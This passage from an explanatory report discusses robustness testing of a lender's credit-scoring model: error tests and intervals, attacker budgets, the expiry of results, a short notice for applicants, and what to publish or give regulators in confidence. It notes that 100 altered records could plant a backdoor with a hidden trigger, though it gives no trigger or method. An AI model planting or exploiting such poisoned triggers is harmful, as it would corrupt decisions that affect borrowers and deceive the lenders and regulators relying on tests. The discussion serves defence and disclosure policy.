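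For the data-entry test, the lender compared the same 800 defaulters before and after adding errors. The errors caused the system to miss 24 it had caught before and to catch 8 it had missed. An interval based on the second result alone would have been 71–77%, which includes the pass mark of about 72% (95% of 76%), so the result would have looked inconclusive. The lender got the narrower range in the table by counting only the borrowers whose outcome changed.

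The lender can assume that an attacker on live applications has unlimited attempts, because this model is simple enough for the lender to calculate the worst case exactly. With a large neural network, the lender would usually have to search for the worst case and would need to report how long it searched.

The expiry terms would burden a lender that retrains every month, but it could rerun most of the tests automatically after each retraining and repeat the slower poisoning tests only when its data sources change. The report would then need to give a separate date for each set of results.

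Applicants would need a much shorter version. It could explain that the system assesses only complete applications within stated limits, and that it identifies about three-quarters of the people who would default but wrongly rejects about a fifth of those who would repay. It could also explain that rejected applicants can correct an entry and ask an officer to review the decision.

### How much to publish

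A detailed report can help attackers as well as users. From the sample report, a dishonest applicant can learn which entries matter, and a supplier can learn that 100 altered records can plant a backdoor. A lender might reasonably want to keep some of this private.

Secrecy is more useful when the information is hard to find in other ways. Anyone who can submit applications and see the decisions can soon find the income limit, so hiding it would mostly inconvenience honest users. Finding a hidden trigger by trial and error, however, could take millions of years, so publishing one that still works would give every reader an attack they could hardly have discovered alone.

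The lender could therefore publish the envelope, the attacker's budget, the results and the expiry date, and give regulators the exact triggers, attack code and unrepaired weaknesses in confidence. Deployers need to know about an unrepaired weakness early enough to protect themselves, even if the details stay private until it is repaired. Confidential evidence is only useful if the regulator has staff who can check it, and outsiders can't confirm that anyone has checked it.

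The standards are also hard for outsiders to examine. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to them, so a refused applicant may not be able to read the definition of robustness that a lender claims to meet. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the writing of the standards more transparent.
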